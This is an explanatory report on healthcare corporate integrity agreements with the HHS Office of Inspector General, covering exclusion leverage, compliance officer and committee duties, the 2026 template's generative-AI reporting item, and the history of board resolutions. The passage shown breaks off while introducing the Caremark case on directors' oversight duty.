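# Board Resolutions and Management Certifications in Healthcare Corporate Integrity Agreements, and Their Possible Use for AI Companies

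## What a corporate integrity agreement is and who signs what

A corporate integrity agreement (CIA) is a contract between a healthcare company and the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which investigates fraud in the department's programmes. It usually accompanies a settlement over allegations that the company defrauded Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, or Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance for people on low incomes. For five years the company must run a prescribed compliance programme, pay outsiders to review it and report to OIG every year. Much of that reporting consists of statements about the company's conduct, signed individually by directors, managers, the chief executive and the compliance officer. Such signed statements might also be used in other industries, including by companies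 that develop the most capable AI models, but how well they would work there depends on what gives them force in health care.

### How a settlement leads to an agreement

Most CIAs arise from cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the federal government recover money, with penalties, from those who knowingly bill it falsely. The Department of Justice conducts these cases. OIG's lawyers have worked on them with the department's attorneys and spoken for HHS for decades, according to Legal 500's *HHS Exclusion Becomes A Two-Headed Monster Featuring CMS And OIG* (2026). Companies that settle typically do not admit liability, as OIG notes on its web page *Corporate Integrity Agreements*.

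A company that pays the settlement still risks exclusion. Section 1128 of the Social Security Act lets HHS exclude a company, which bans payment by Medicare, Medicaid and all other federal health care programmes. Exclusion is mandatory for some offences, such as felony healthcare fraud, and then lasts at least five years. For others it is permissive, meaning that HHS may choose whether to exclude. The relevant permissive ground, section 1128(b)(7), covers fraud, kickbacks and similar conduct. HHS can use it without a criminal conviction if it determines that the company submitted false claims or broke the Anti-Kickback Statute, the law against paying for referrals of federally insured patients. So conduct that makes a company liable under the False Claims Act for Medicare or Medicaid billing also exposes it to exclusion.

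A CIA settles that second matter. The company accepts the compliance duties, and in return OIG releases its claim to exclude the company under section 1128(b)(7) for the conduct covered by the settlement. The company can keep billing, and OIG gains five years of reports and access it would not otherwise have.

The duties are costly, but for a company that depends on Medicare and Medicaid, the alternative, exclusion, can end the business. Federal programmes may not pay for anything that an excluded company furnishes, orders or prescribes, regardless of who bills for it. A hospital cannot collect federal payment for an excluded employee's work, and HHS applies the rule to drugs and devices from an excluded manufacturer. Trading partners also have reason to leave, because an organisation that employs or contracts with an excluded party for federally paid services risks civil penalties if it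 knew or should have known of the exclusion, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *From Announcement To Authority* (2026). Commercial insurers typically refuse to deal with excluded parties too, which is why lawyers often call exclusion the "nuclear option", according to Legal 500's *CMS* (2026). OIG's leverage therefore depends on how much of a company's income comes, directly or through its customers, from federal payment.

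### Who gets an agreement, and who refuses one

OIG does not ask for a CIA in every False Claims Act case. Its nonbinding *Criteria for Implementing Permissive Exclusion Authority Under Section 1128(b)(7)* focus on the future risk a company poses to the federal programmes. The current version, from April 2016, starts from a presumption of exclusion that the circumstances of a case may rebut, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory in *OIG Releases Revised Policy Statement on Exclusion Authority* (2016). OIG considers the company's conduct, cooperation with the government, efforts to put things right and compliance history.

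That assessment leads to one of five outcomes, which HHS OIG arranges on a "risk spectrum". From highest risk to lowest, they are exclusion, heightened scrutiny, integrity obligations (in practice, a CIA), no further action, and release of OIG's exclusion claim. OIG grants the release without asking for anything, usually because the company disclosed the conduct itself and cooperated in good faith.

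Heightened scrutiny sits above integrity obligations on this scale because OIG uses it for companies that it thinks need a CIA but will not sign one. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary of the criteria, OIG then considers whether other tools, such as monitoring it imposes unilaterally, would suffice instead of exclusion. OIG names these companies on a public Heightened Scrutiny list.

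OIG entered into only 15 CIAs in 2025, slightly fewer than in earlier years, and identified three entities that had refused one and gone on the list, according to *HHS-OIG Review 2025*, an annual survey by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. OIG's web page recorded another refusal, by Negril Incorporated, on 21 September 2026. The companies that sign vary greatly in size. The same page lists an agreement with Quest Diagnostics, the national laboratory company, effective 5 November 2026, and several with medical practices that signed together with an individual doctor.

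Exclusions are far more common. OIG reported 2,837 in fiscal year 2025, but that figure includes individuals as well as companies and is not the number of firms that refused a CIA. The refusals are better evidence of how hard OIG presses companies to sign. Three companies refused in one year and were placed under scrutiny rather than excluded immediately, despite the written presumption in favor of exclusion. A company that refuses does not get the release, and OIG keeps its claim to exclude it, but refusal is still a realistic option for a company that judges exclusion unlikely.

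### A second agency that can exclude

That calculation became harder in 2026. OIG had been the only body exercising the exclusion power since 1988, when the health secretary delegated it to OIG. In July 2026 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the two programmes, would also have exclusion powers. Mondaq's *CMS Enforcement Arsenal Expands To Share OIG’s Exclusion Authority* reported that the inspector general, March Bell, welcomed the plan as a "force multiplier" and that the CMS administrator, Mehmet Oz, promised to use the power "judiciously". Kennedy published the formal delegation on 14 October, and it took effect immediately.

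CMS received authority to exclude on the permissive grounds in section 1128(b), including (b)(7), but not authority over mandatory exclusion. It may not hold hearings or issue regulations. OIG keeps all its authority, so HHS now has two bodies that can exclude a company on the same grounds. Kennedy also ratified any earlier use of the power by CMS officials. Mondaq's *HHS Delegates Permissive Exclusion Authority To CMS* (2026) treats this as a sign that CMS may have begun using the power before the notice appeared.

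Little is known about how OIG and CMS will divide the work. The October notice contains no procedure for coordination, and lawyers do not know whether CMS will apply OIG's criteria. For CIAs, the pressing question is whether a release from OIG still protects a company. According to Arnold & Porter, nothing in the notice obliges a company to obtain a release from each agency, or shows that CMS may reopen matters that a binding agreement has resolved. The firm advises companies to clarify the scope of the release early in negotiations. National Law Review's *CMS Receives Its Exclusion Authority* (2026) suggests that both agencies might have to agree to a CIA, which could lead to delays or vetoes, and recommends that defendants consider asking for a clause that keeps CMS out. It also expects legal challenges, because the statute contemplates exclusion through OIG. At the end of November 2026,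 it was unclear whether CMS would demand its own compliance obligations.

CMS's power to exclude companies could make a CIA either less or more attractive to them. If CMS can exclude a company that OIG has released, the company gets less protection than before in return for five years of compliance duties. If a release binds the whole department, refusing a CIA becomes riskier because a second agency could exclude the company.

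### The people

HHS OIG's April 2026 *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Modern Nuclear, Inc. shows the current form. The company signed it alongside a settlement with the United States. It follows the rewritten 2026 template, which first appeared in an agreement with Kinex Medical on 2 March and which OIG presented publicly on 30 April. Seven people or bodies have roles in the agreement.

- The board of directors oversees the company's compliance and must include at least one member who is not an owner, employee or executive.
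- The chief executive certifies the company's reports to OIG jointly with the Compliance Officer.
- The Compliance Officer is an employee who runs the compliance programme and reports directly to the chief executive or the board.
- The Compliance Committee, which the Compliance Officer chairs, brings together the leaders of departments such as billing, finance and sales to help run the programme.
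- Certifying Covered Persons are the managers who certify their own divisions or departments each year, and in this agreement they are the president, the chief executive and anyone else whom OIG designates.
- The Compliance Expert is an outside specialist whom the board hires to review the effectiveness of the compliance programme in the first and fourth years.
- The Independent Review Organization (IRO) is an outside reviewer that, at Modern Nuclear, examines a random sample of 50 financial arrangements each year between the company and those who send it business or receive business from it.

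The task of the independent review organization (IRO) depends on the alleged misconduct. Modern Nuclear's agreement focuses on kickbacks and referrals by doctors with a financial interest, so its IRO examines contracts and payments. In a false billing case, the IRO would test a sample of claims.

### The calendar

The five-year term starts on the Effective Date, the day the last party signs. For Modern Nuclear that was 10 April 2026, and every other date is counted from it.

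Most of the structure must exist within 90 days, which for Modern Nuclear meant by 9 July 2026. By then the company had to appoint its Compliance Officer and Compliance Committee and engage the IRO, and the board had to retain the Compliance Expert. The company also had to write its policies and a training plan, train the directors and the committee, set up a programme for staff to report suspected violations anonymously, and devise a yearly risk assessment. Because the case concerned kickbacks, it needed a central system for tracking and approving its financial arrangements. It had to check all its Covered Persons (owners, officers, directors, employees and certain contractors and doctors) against the federal and state lists of excluded people, and must repeat the check every month.

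An implementation report is due within 120 days, here by 8 August 2026. It consists largely of names, plans and descriptions. The company identifies its Certifying Covered Persons in the report, but within the company only the chief executive and the Compliance Officer certify anything at this stage, and the board does not yet pass a resolution. OIG has 30 days after receiving the details of the IRO to object to the choice. If it does not object, the company may continue with that reviewer.

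Five one-year Reporting Periods run from the Effective Date. Modern Nuclear's first ends on 9 April 2027, and its first annual report must reach OIG within 60 days, by 8 June 2027. The report must contain 28 items, including the board's resolution, the managers' certifications, the IRO's report with the company's response, and a summary of staff disclosures that relate to federal programmes. A new item requires the company to state whether it used generative AI in its compliance programme or in preparing the report and, if so, to explain how and verify that it checked the accuracy of the result.

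Much of the work has to be done within those 60 days. The board adopts its resolution after the reporting period closes. The IRO samples from arrangements the company made or renewed during the period, so the full set is not available until the period ends. In the first and fourth years, the submission also includes the Compliance Expert's report and the board's written response. A company may request an extension, but OIG must receive the request at least one day before the deadline. If OIG does not grant one, it may demand a penalty for each day the submission is late.

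The company must report some events to OIG without waiting for the annual report. It has 30 days to report a probable violation of the healthcare fraud laws after determining that one exists, 30 days to report a government investigation into alleged crime or fraud, and five days to report a change of Compliance Officer. If the company sells the business, the agreement binds the buyer unless OIG grants an exemption.

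Before the fourth year ends, the company must write a Transition Plan, approved by the board, that sets out whether and how its compliance programme will keep these elements once the agreement expires. Modern Nuclear's fifth and last annual report is due on 8 June 2031. OIG keeps its rights to inspect the company and penalise breaches for 120 days after it receives that report, or any further documents it requests about it.

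Over the full term, a chief executive signs eleven of the statements in the table: one with the implementation report, five with the annual reports and five as a Certifying Covered Person. A chief executive who also sits on the board signs five resolutions as well. The table is based on HHS OIG's agreement with Modern Nuclear.

| Who signs | About what | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member of the board | The board's review of the compliance programme and its conclusion about the programme's effectiveness | OIG, in the annual report | Yearly, after each Reporting Period |
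| Each Certifying Covered Person | Compliance of his or her own division or department | The company and the United States, in the annual report | Yearly |
| Chief executive and Compliance Officer | Implementation of the CIA, the controls against kickbacks, and the accuracy of the implementation report | OIG | Once, within 120 days |
| Chief executive and Compliance Officer | The same matters for the year, and whether the IRO received complete and accurate documents | OIG, in the annual report | Yearly |
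| Compliance Expert | Its independence from the company | OIG, through the company's reports | With the implementation report, then with its reviews for years one and four |
| IRO | Its independence and objectivity | OIG, through the company's reports | On engagement, then yearly |
| The company and the other party to a financial arrangement | Their commitment to comply with the law, including the Anti-Kickback Statute | Each other, in the written contract, which OIG may inspect | With each new or renewed written arrangement |

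## The compliance officer and the compliance committee

The directors and executives who sign statements to OIG see little of the conduct they vouch for, since they do not read patients' records or check individual claims themselves. They depend on what the Compliance Officer and the Compliance Committee collect, mainly through a yearly risk assessment and a log of concerns raised by staff. In its resolution, the board states that it has inquired into the performance of the officer and the committee.

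HHS OIG's *General Compliance Program Guidance* (November 2023) describes how the officer and the committee should work in any healthcare company. The guidance is voluntary, but the 2026 template turns much of it into contract terms, according to *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. HHS OIG's agreement with Modern Nuclear contains those terms. A later 2026 agreement with Family Health Care Associates, a group of related companies, repeats the wording on the officer and the committee, so the terms are standard.

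### The Compliance Officer

Even if Modern Nuclear's Compliance Officer reports to the chief executive, the officer must have direct and independent access to the board at any time. The officer can therefore raise a concern about the chief executive without the chief executive's permission. The officer must also have enough stature to deal as an equal with every other leader who reports to the chief executive or the board. The officer needs that stature to get information from those leaders and to tell them when their departments are at fault.

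The agreement also bars the officer from leading the legal or finance functions, reporting to them, or giving the company legal or financial advice. The officer may not be responsible, even indirectly, for delivering care, billing and coding, submitting claims, medical review, administrative appeals or contracting. OIG can object to any other duty that it thinks would interfere with the role. Its guidance explains that other duties might impair the officer's ability to identify and raise risks. An officer who ran billing would be checking his or her own work, and an officer who reported to the general counsel would depend on the person who defends the company against the government.

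The officer's ten listed duties include advising executives on the compliance risks of their business decisions and planning audits with the internal audit, risk and quality departments. At least once a quarter, the officer must report to the board on how the programme is working and what it needs, the risks the company faces and how it addresses or could address them, and the CIA's reporting requirements.

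The agreement protects the officer's independence only in part. OIG's guidance recommends that the officer have authority to review all relevant documents and interview anyone in the organisation, but the agreement does not spell out those powers and leaves the board to ensure that the officer has enough authority and resources. The guidance also says that the officer should be able to warn the board without fear of personal or financial repercussions. The agreement prohibits retaliation against people who use the disclosure programme, but it does not specifically protect the officer's pay or position. A company that replaces its officer must notify OIG, but does not need OIG's or the board's consent.

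### The Compliance Committee

The committee exists to support the compliance officer. The agreement's examples of members include the leaders of billing, finance, sales, clinical care, medical records, internal audit, risk, quality, legal affairs, human resources, information technology and artificial intelligence. Because these are examples, a small company presumably does not have to create a department it lacks.

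Every member must have the authority and ability to speak for his or her department. A deputy who had to ask a superior before answering could not commit the billing department to a new check on claims. The committee must meet at least quarterly, and it has seven listed duties:

- It analyses the legal and regulatory requirements that apply to the company.
- It analyses and develops the compliance policies and procedures, and reviews them every year.
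- It monitors internal systems and controls and recommends new ones.
- It assesses what training staff need and whether the training works, with a review at least once a year.
- It carries out and oversees the risk assessment.
- It develops the disclosure programme and encourages staff to report concerns.
- It develops and implements the Transition Plan.

In a kickback case such as Modern Nuclear's, the committee also receives the results of the company's yearly audit of its procedures for financial arrangements.

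Committee members receive training in the first 90 days on their duties and the company's expectations. Anyone who joins later has 30 days to complete it. Such training is needed because, according to OIG's guidance, members sometimes think their role is to oversee the Compliance Officer, when it is to support the officer's work.

### The yearly risk assessment

The committee must run a five-step risk assessment at least once a year. An invented example shows how the steps work together. Medicare pays only for medically reasonable and necessary services, so a clinic that bills for a scan needs a diagnosis that the patient's record supports. Suppose one doctor at a clinic orders 1,000 scans a year, for which Medicare pays $300 each, and often enters a diagnosis that the records do not support.

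1. **Identify potential risks.** The committee compares the doctors' billing and notices that this doctor enters the diagnosis three times as often as colleagues do. OIG's guidance recommends looking for such outliers and notes that ordinary spreadsheet software can be enough.
2. **Assess their severity.** A clinician reads 40 of the doctor's records and finds six, or 15%, without support. Across 1,000 scans, that suggests about 150 unsupported claims worth $45,000 a year, although a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate.
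3. **Evaluate and prioritise them.** The committee weighs this risk against others, such as late checks of the exclusion lists, and puts it first because the clinic is collecting federal money on these claims every week.
4. **Develop and implement work plans or audit plans.** Internal audit reviews a larger sample covering every doctor. The billing department holds each scan claim until someone has matched the diagnosis to the record, and the doctor receives training.
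5. **Monitor whether the plans work.** Six months later the clinician reads another 40 records. If five or six still lack support, the plan has failed and the committee has to change it.

The company summarises the risks, plans, audits and corrective actions in its annual report, and OIG can ask for the underlying documents. The clinic must also repay the money. It has to report the billing to OIG within 30 days only if a reasonable person would consider it a probable violation. If the clinic concludes that the doctor made honest mistakes, OIG may learn of the repayment only from the annual report's summary of refunds. The earlier template, which HHS OIG used in its December 2025 agreement with Bethany Medical Center, was stricter because it required companies to report any substantial overpayment within 30 days.

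### The disclosure log

The disclosure programme lets staff bring problems to the company, in addition to those the company looks for in its risk assessment. Employees can go to the Compliance Officer or report anonymously, and the company may not require them to speak to a manager first. The officer, or someone the officer designates, must log every disclosure within three days after the compliance programme receives it, whether or not it concerns a possible violation of law.

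Each log entry includes a factual summary, the date received, the person or department reviewing the matter, the status of the review, the findings, any corrective action, any change to policy or process, the date resolved, and any referral to federal or state authorities. If a billing clerk at the invented clinic reported anonymously that one doctor's diagnoses did not match the records, the log would show who reviewed the report and what they found.

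The officer must regularly share information about disclosures and investigations with the committee, the chief executive and the board. The agreement does not specify how often or require the officer to show them the log. For each disclosure, the summary in the annual report only has to include a description, the resolution and two dates, but OIG can ask for the complete log.

Concerns that a company ignores may reach the government anyway. According to the Justice Department announcement on HHS OIG's web page *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Kinex Medical Company, LLC*, the government investigated Kinex, a seller of medical braces, after a whistleblower provided information. Kinex paid $6,925,000 to settle the resulting allegations of false claims. The announcement does not say whether the whistleblower had first complained inside the company. According to OIG's guidance, some employees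 sue under the False Claims Act out of frustration when senior leaders fail to act.

### The generative AI provisions

The Kinex agreement was the first CIA in which OIG addressed artificial intelligence, according to Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026). It adds the leader responsible for artificial intelligence to the compliance committee's suggested members, but gives that person no duties beyond those of the other members. It also requires the company to include a statement on generative AI in each annual report, even if the company used none. Modern Nuclear's agreement contains the same provisions.

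Under the agreement, the AI statement covers only the use of generative AI in the compliance programme or in preparing the annual report, though Barnes & Thornburg describes it more broadly as reporting on the use of generative AI within the organisation. A company that uses AI to write patients' notes or choose billing codes does not have to report that in the statement, although the risk assessment ought to consider any risk it creates for federal programmes.

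The duty to check accuracy is narrower still, since it applies only to parts of the annual report that generative AI drafted or helped to draft. If Modern Nuclear used a chatbot to sort staff disclosures by urgency, it would have to say so and explain how, but it would not have to verify that the chatbot had sorted them correctly. The agreement defines "GAI" only as generative artificial intelligence, so companies must decide for themselves which software counts. The chief executive and the Compliance Officer nevertheless certify the accuracy of the whole report, including its statement about the use of generative AI.

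### What is new

The table compares OIG's voluntary guidance with an agreement on the earlier template and one on the 2026 template.

| Matter | HHS OIG's guidance, November 2023 | HHS OIG and Bethany Medical Center, December 2025 | HHS OIG and Modern Nuclear, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's superior | Chief executive or board | Chief executive | Chief executive or board |
| Officer's standing | Equal of other senior leaders | Member of senior management | Equal of other senior leaders |
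| Limits on the officer's other work | No legal, finance, care delivery or billing role; warning about conflicts in contracting, medical review and appeals | No legal role; may not be, or report to, the general counsel or chief financial officer | No role in any of the areas covered by the guidance |
| Committee members | Department leaders, with examples | Senior managers needed to meet the CIA's requirements | Department leaders, with examples that include AI |
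| Committee training | Before a member joins | No separate requirement | Within 90 days, or 30 days for later members |
| Disclosure log | Prompt entry, with suggested contents | Six items within two business days | Nine items within three days |
| Generative AI statement | Not applicable | None | In every annual report |

OIG has mostly made existing advice on the compliance officer's role binding. Hall Render's *OIG's New CIA Template Enhances Compliance Obligations for Health Care Organizations* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the templates, counts ten detailed duties for the officer, up from four broad ones.

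The risk assessment changed less than the law firms Arnold & Porter and Hall Render suggest. Both present the five-step method as new, but Bethany's agreement already had five steps. It combined identifying and prioritising risks in one step and had separate steps for carrying out plans, correcting problems found in audits, and tracking results. The 2026 version adds an explicit assessment of severity and no longer lists corrective action as its own step, although the company must still summarise its corrective plans in the annual report.

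Some of the terms governing the committee are also older than the template. HHS OIG's *VirtuOx, Inc. Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2022) already listed billing, clinical, human resources, audit and operations as examples of departments whose executives should sit on the committee. Kirchner (2023) found that the 2022 agreements specifically required the committee to oversee policies, training and the risk assessment.

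The template leaves out some of OIG's advice. In its guidance, OIG recommends that attendance and participation in the committee count towards each member's performance evaluation and pay, which the template does not require. OIG also advises the committee to evaluate the effectiveness of the whole programme, but the template gives that task to the Compliance Expert. Under the template, companies now report changes in the committee's membership in the annual report, whereas Bethany must report them within 15 business days.

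### Where information can be lost

The invented clinic's unsupported diagnoses might never reach the board if, for example, the billing clerk tells a supervisor who dismisses the concern. The three-day deadline starts only when the compliance programme receives a disclosure, and the agreement does not expressly require managers to pass concerns on. OIG's guidance recommends logging concerns raised with any leader, and Arnold & Porter reports that OIG stressed the importance of tracking emails and reports from managers, but a company could still miss a conversation that nobody wrote down.

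On the committee, the clinical leader represents the doctors. That leader knows the department best but may have reason to play down its failures, especially if he or she must certify its compliance. Leaders of billing or internal audit can challenge the clinical leader's account only if they have their own data. If they don't, the committee may give the department's risks a low priority and audit something else. The board must periodically evaluate whether the risk assessment process works, but it does not have to review how each risk is ranked.

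Most of what reaches the board passes through the Compliance Officer, who chairs the committee, oversees the log and writes the quarterly report. If the officer misjudges a problem or fears the chief executive's reaction, directors may not hear about it. Private sessions between the board and the officer reduce the risk that fear will keep the officer silent, but they cannot correct a misjudgement the officer does not recognise.

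Some companies have no board. Family Health Care Associates told OIG that its owners would perform the board's functions, and OIG's November 2025 agreement with the medical practice Advanced Pain Care assigns them to its owner. In these companies, the compliance officer reports to owners with a direct financial interest in the business, and there is no independent director to question the report. OIG could discover an omission from the report by requesting the committee's minutes, the full log of disclosures or the officer's written reports. Unless it asks, it receives only the dates of the committee's meetings and of the officer's reports to the board, along with the company's own summaries of its risk assessment and disclosures.

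## The board's annual resolution

Each year, the directors of a company under a CIA must sign a resolution stating their conclusion about the compliance programme, which the Compliance Officer and the Compliance Committee run. OIG provides the required two-sentence text, and the harder task for directors is learning enough about the programme to sign it honestly.

### The wording

HHS OIG's agreement with Modern Nuclear sets minimum wording for the resolution, so the board may add to it but not leave anything out.

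The directors begin by stating that they have made a "reasonable inquiry", a term the agreement does not define. In an alert on the 2008 and 2009 agreements, the law firm Epstein Becker Green expected the term's meaning to depend on the facts of each case. The firm asked which reports and interviews directors should request so that gaps in their knowledge would not by themselves suggest a failure of duty.

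*Corporate Responsibility and Corporate Compliance*, a 2003 booklet for directors from HHS OIG and the American Health Lawyers Association, treats reasonable inquiry as part of the ordinary duty of care. It says directors should ask management for the information a prudent person in their position would want. They need not know everything, or search for wrongdoing when nothing has aroused suspicion, and they may rely in good faith on officers and outside advisers. But if a major government investigation or signs of fraud arise, directors must keep asking until their concerns are resolved.

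A company usually signs a CIA after such an investigation, so its directors have been warned before the first resolution is due. They would find it hard to argue that they could simply trust management, at least on the matters the government investigated.

The inquiry must cover "the operations" of the compliance programme, including the performance of the Compliance Officer and the Compliance Committee. Besides reading reports, directors therefore need to judge whether the officer has enough authority and staff and whether the committee examines the important risks. They do not state that they have looked at claims, contracts or patients' records. The resolution also does not mention the findings of the Compliance Expert or the IRO, although a board that ignored those findings could hardly call its inquiry reasonable.

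The qualifier "to the best of its knowledge" applies to the board's conclusion about the programme, but not to its statement that it made an inquiry. The resolution is therefore still true if the directors looked carefully and missed a well-hidden fraud, but false if they made no inquiry, however little they knew. The qualifier refers to the board's knowledge rather than each director's. If one director knows of a problem and has not told the others, the agreement does not settle whether the board knows of it, and that director would be unwise to rely on the qualifier.

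The directors conclude that the company "has implemented an effective compliance program" to meet the requirements of the federal programmes and the CIA. "Effective" is not defined, but it must mean more than having policies and holding meetings. The directors do not state that the company obeyed the law all year, though the managers' certifications come closer to that. A programme that catches false claims may be effective if the company repays the money. Twelve months without a reported concern may not mean that a programme is effective.

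The text also does not tie the conclusion to a date. The board adopts its resolution after the Reporting Period has closed and concludes that the company "has implemented" the programme, without saying that the programme worked throughout the period. A board could therefore reasonably take into account a fix made between the end of the period and the day of signing.

The resolution is a statement by the board, so directors do not sign it in the first person. The agreement requires every director to sign, including executives and owners who sit on the board, and makes no provision for dissent. One director who refuses can apparently prevent the board from delivering the resolution, which gives a lone sceptic more bargaining power than in an ordinary vote.

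### When the board cannot sign

A board that cannot adopt the resolution may say so, and must then explain in writing why it cannot and what steps it is taking to put an effective programme in place. The agreement does not set a form or length for the explanation, but the directors must already have begun to act in order to describe these steps.

Managers who certify their departments may list exceptions in writing below the certification, but the agreement does not expressly offer directors the same option. The required text is only a minimum, though, so a board can sign it and add a paragraph about a weakness, provided that the weakness does not contradict the conclusion that the programme is effective.

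OIG may ask for the information the board relied on when it signed the resolution. A separate clause lets it ask for anything the Compliance Expert gave the board and for the minutes of their meetings. Directors therefore have a reason to keep the compliance officer's quarterly reports and a record of the questions they asked and the answers they received. But OIG receives this material only if it asks, and the first clause covers only what the board relied on, which might not include a warning that the directors read and dismissed.

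Some earlier agreements required the board to report what it had reviewed. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Millcreek Community Hospital* (2019), for example, required the directors to send OIG a description of the documents they had reviewed and any further steps they had taken, such as hiring an independent adviser. OIG could then see how much material the directors had reviewed without having to ask. The section on board oversight in Modern Nuclear's agreement has no such requirement.

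### What the directors have to go on

The agreement gives the board several supports for its inquiry, and they vary in strength.

If the board has only the one independent member that the agreement requires, that member can ask awkward questions and refuse to sign the resolution, but the other members can outvote them on every decision about how to respond to the answers.

The board must meet at least quarterly to review the compliance programme and the performance of the compliance officer and compliance committee. A director who attends will have heard about the programme several times before the annual resolution is due.

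**Private sessions.** The agreement describes a meeting between the board and the Compliance Officer with no other company leaders, lawyers or employees present. A chief executive who sits on the board would presumably have to leave the room. But the agreement gives this meeting only as an example of how the board might do its review, so a board that never held one could argue that it had still met its duty.

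The directors' training covers governance, the risks of a healthcare business, ways to oversee it and OIG's guidance for boards. New directors have 30 days to complete it. The Compliance Committee reviews the course every year and updates it where necessary. The committee's members, whose performance the directors must judge, therefore help decide what the directors learn about judging it.

**The Compliance Expert.** The expert reviews the effectiveness of the whole programme, on which the directors must also reach a conclusion. The company may not employ or otherwise engage the expert, who must have no past or present relationship with it that would make a reasonable person doubt his or her objectivity. The expert writes a report with recommendations, and the board must respond with a written plan to correct the issues they raise. OIG enforces the deadline for hiring an expert, and its list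 of penalties includes late engagement among the failures of a company called Point Loma.

The Compliance Expert is the strongest of these supports, because the expert need not depend on the Compliance Officer's account. *Tenet's CIA* (Andrews, Renjilian and colleagues, 2012), a conference presentation by the chief compliance officer of the hospital company Tenet Healthcare and outside consultants, shows what a thorough review involves. One of the consultants described the role of the board's adviser. In the first year, the adviser interviewed key staff and read the programme's documents to learn how it worked. The adviser then tested samples of hotline reports and internal audits, and some areas of billing codes that the IRO did not examine. In three of the five years, the review included a survey that asked employees, for example, whether they knew how to report a concern. The adviser also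 followed up earlier recommendations and studied the IRO's findings, which formed part of the basis for the board's resolution.

That account comes from people who did the work and had reason to present it well. It shows what a board can obtain, but not how many boards do. Tenet's directors had this help every year, whereas Modern Nuclear's will have an expert's review only for the first and fourth resolutions. For the other three, they must rely on the officer, the IRO and their own questions.

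### From Tenet to the 2026 template

The resolution in its present form began with the Tenet agreement. HHS OIG's agreement with Tenet took effect on 27 September 2006, when the last party signed it. Tenet Healthcare (2006) gave the same date in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stated that the term would end on 26 September 2011. Three months before the signing, Tenet had agreed to pay more than $900 million over allegations that included inflated charges, unsupported billing codes and kickbacks to doctors.

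Tenet was already subject to a CIA from 1994, according to a Justice Department settlement document. In the 2006 settlement, the Justice Department alleged that Tenet had certified its compliance every year from 1992 to 1998 while knowing of billing codes that patients' records did not support. That history may explain why OIG wanted directors from outside management to sign as well. HHS OIG's *OIG Executes Tenet Corporate Integrity Agreement*, the announcement of 28 September 2006, called the board provisions "unprecedented". According to Epstein Becker Green, a 2005 agreement with the rehabilitation company HealthSouth had already required board oversight, but in less detail.

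OIG then extended the board resolution requirement to the drug industry. Cephalon accepted similar terms in September 2008, and Eli Lilly signed its agreement on 14 January 2009 as part of the settlement over its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. Eli Lilly gives the effective date as 13 February. Until then, Epstein Becker Green notes, agreements with drug makers had generally required only that the compliance officer report to the board at least quarterly. The new agreements required directors to arrange a review, reach a conclusion and sign it.

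In September 2013, OIG used a shorter version of the resolution in an agreement with a single medical centre, the *Hutchinson Regional Medical Center Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2013). Sternberg's *HHS-OIG Corporate Integrity Agreements Are Now Aiming at Corporate Directors and Executives* (2013) called such certifications "sobering" for large organisations, where even a rigorous programme will miss some serious violations. Kusserow's *Board Level Mandates in Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2016) reported that the clause was common by January 2016, and the wording it quotes is nearly identical to that of the 2026 template.

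The table compares the four texts.

| | Tenet, 2006 | Eli Lilly, 2009 | Hutchinson Regional, 2013 | Modern Nuclear, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Every member of a committee of independent directors | Every member of a committee of at least three directors, all independent | Every member of the board or of a board committee | Every member of the board |
| Independent members required | All | All | Some | At least one |
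| Inquiry | "Reasonable and due" | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" |
| What the text names as part of the inquiry | Compliance officers and committees at three levels of the company, and the departments for compliance and clinical quality | The programme's effectiveness, and updates from the compliance officer and staff | Performance of the officer and the committee | Performance of the officer and the committee |
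| Programme review mentioned in the text | Yes, with an independent expert | Yes | No | No |
| Conclusion limited by the board's knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The resolution's conclusion has barely changed in twenty years, but the evidence behind it has. Tenet's directors had to state that they had hired an expert and studied the results of that year's review, so a director who signed without a review would have made a false statement of fact. Modern Nuclear's directors state only that they inquired. Their agreement requires an expert in two years out of five, but that requirement is not in the text they sign.

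Because of the change in who signs, executives on the board can no longer leave the resolution to independent colleagues. They often know the most about the business, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavorable answer, and a board with one independent member can consist almost entirely of executives.

A signed resolution did not guarantee good conduct even at Tenet, the company for which OIG devised it. Tenet paid $513 million in 2016 over kickbacks for patient referrals, and the criminal charges included allegations that executives had made false certifications while the company was under a CIA, according to JD Supra.

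### Owners in place of a board

The resolution assumes a board that is somewhat separate from management. Family Health Care Associates, a group of related companies, lacks that separation because its owners perform the board's functions. HHS OIG's agreement with the group nevertheless uses the same resolution text as its agreement with Modern Nuclear.

Some of the board requirements fit a group of owners poorly. The agreement still requires the board to include at least one independent member, such as a non-owner, which a group of owners cannot supply. A footnote transfers the board's functions to the owners without mentioning the board's membership, so the natural reading is that the requirement applies only if the group creates a board. The private session with the Compliance Officer also fits poorly, because owners who run the business cannot meet the officer without the company's leaders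 present.

The agreement names the managing member as one of the Certifying Covered Persons. In a company of this type, the managing member is normally an owner. If so, the same person will certify a department's compliance, evaluate the officer who monitors it, and sign the resolution stating that the whole programme is effective.

The text may bind owners more tightly than directors in one respect, because the knowledge qualifier protects people who are far from the work. An owner who sees the billing every week knows far more than an outside director who attends four meetings a year, and so has much less room to plead ignorance. The statement from Family Health Care Associates is therefore better informed than one from a large company's board, but no disinterested person vouches for it.

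OIG seems to have allowed for this. It can move the Compliance Expert's reviews to other years or require an additional one, which the corresponding section of Modern Nuclear's agreement does not provide for. In a company run by its owners, only the expert and the IRO review the programme independently before the report reaches OIG, so an extra review is more useful there than it would be to a board with several outside directors.

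### The duty directors already had

Directors had a duty to oversee compliance long before OIG asked them to sign resolutions. The best-known statement of that duty came from a case about Caremark, a healthcare company, in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Caremark had entered a criminal plea and paid a civil settlement over kickbacks to doctors and improper billing of federal programmes. A shareholder then sued its directors for failing to supervise the employees responsible.

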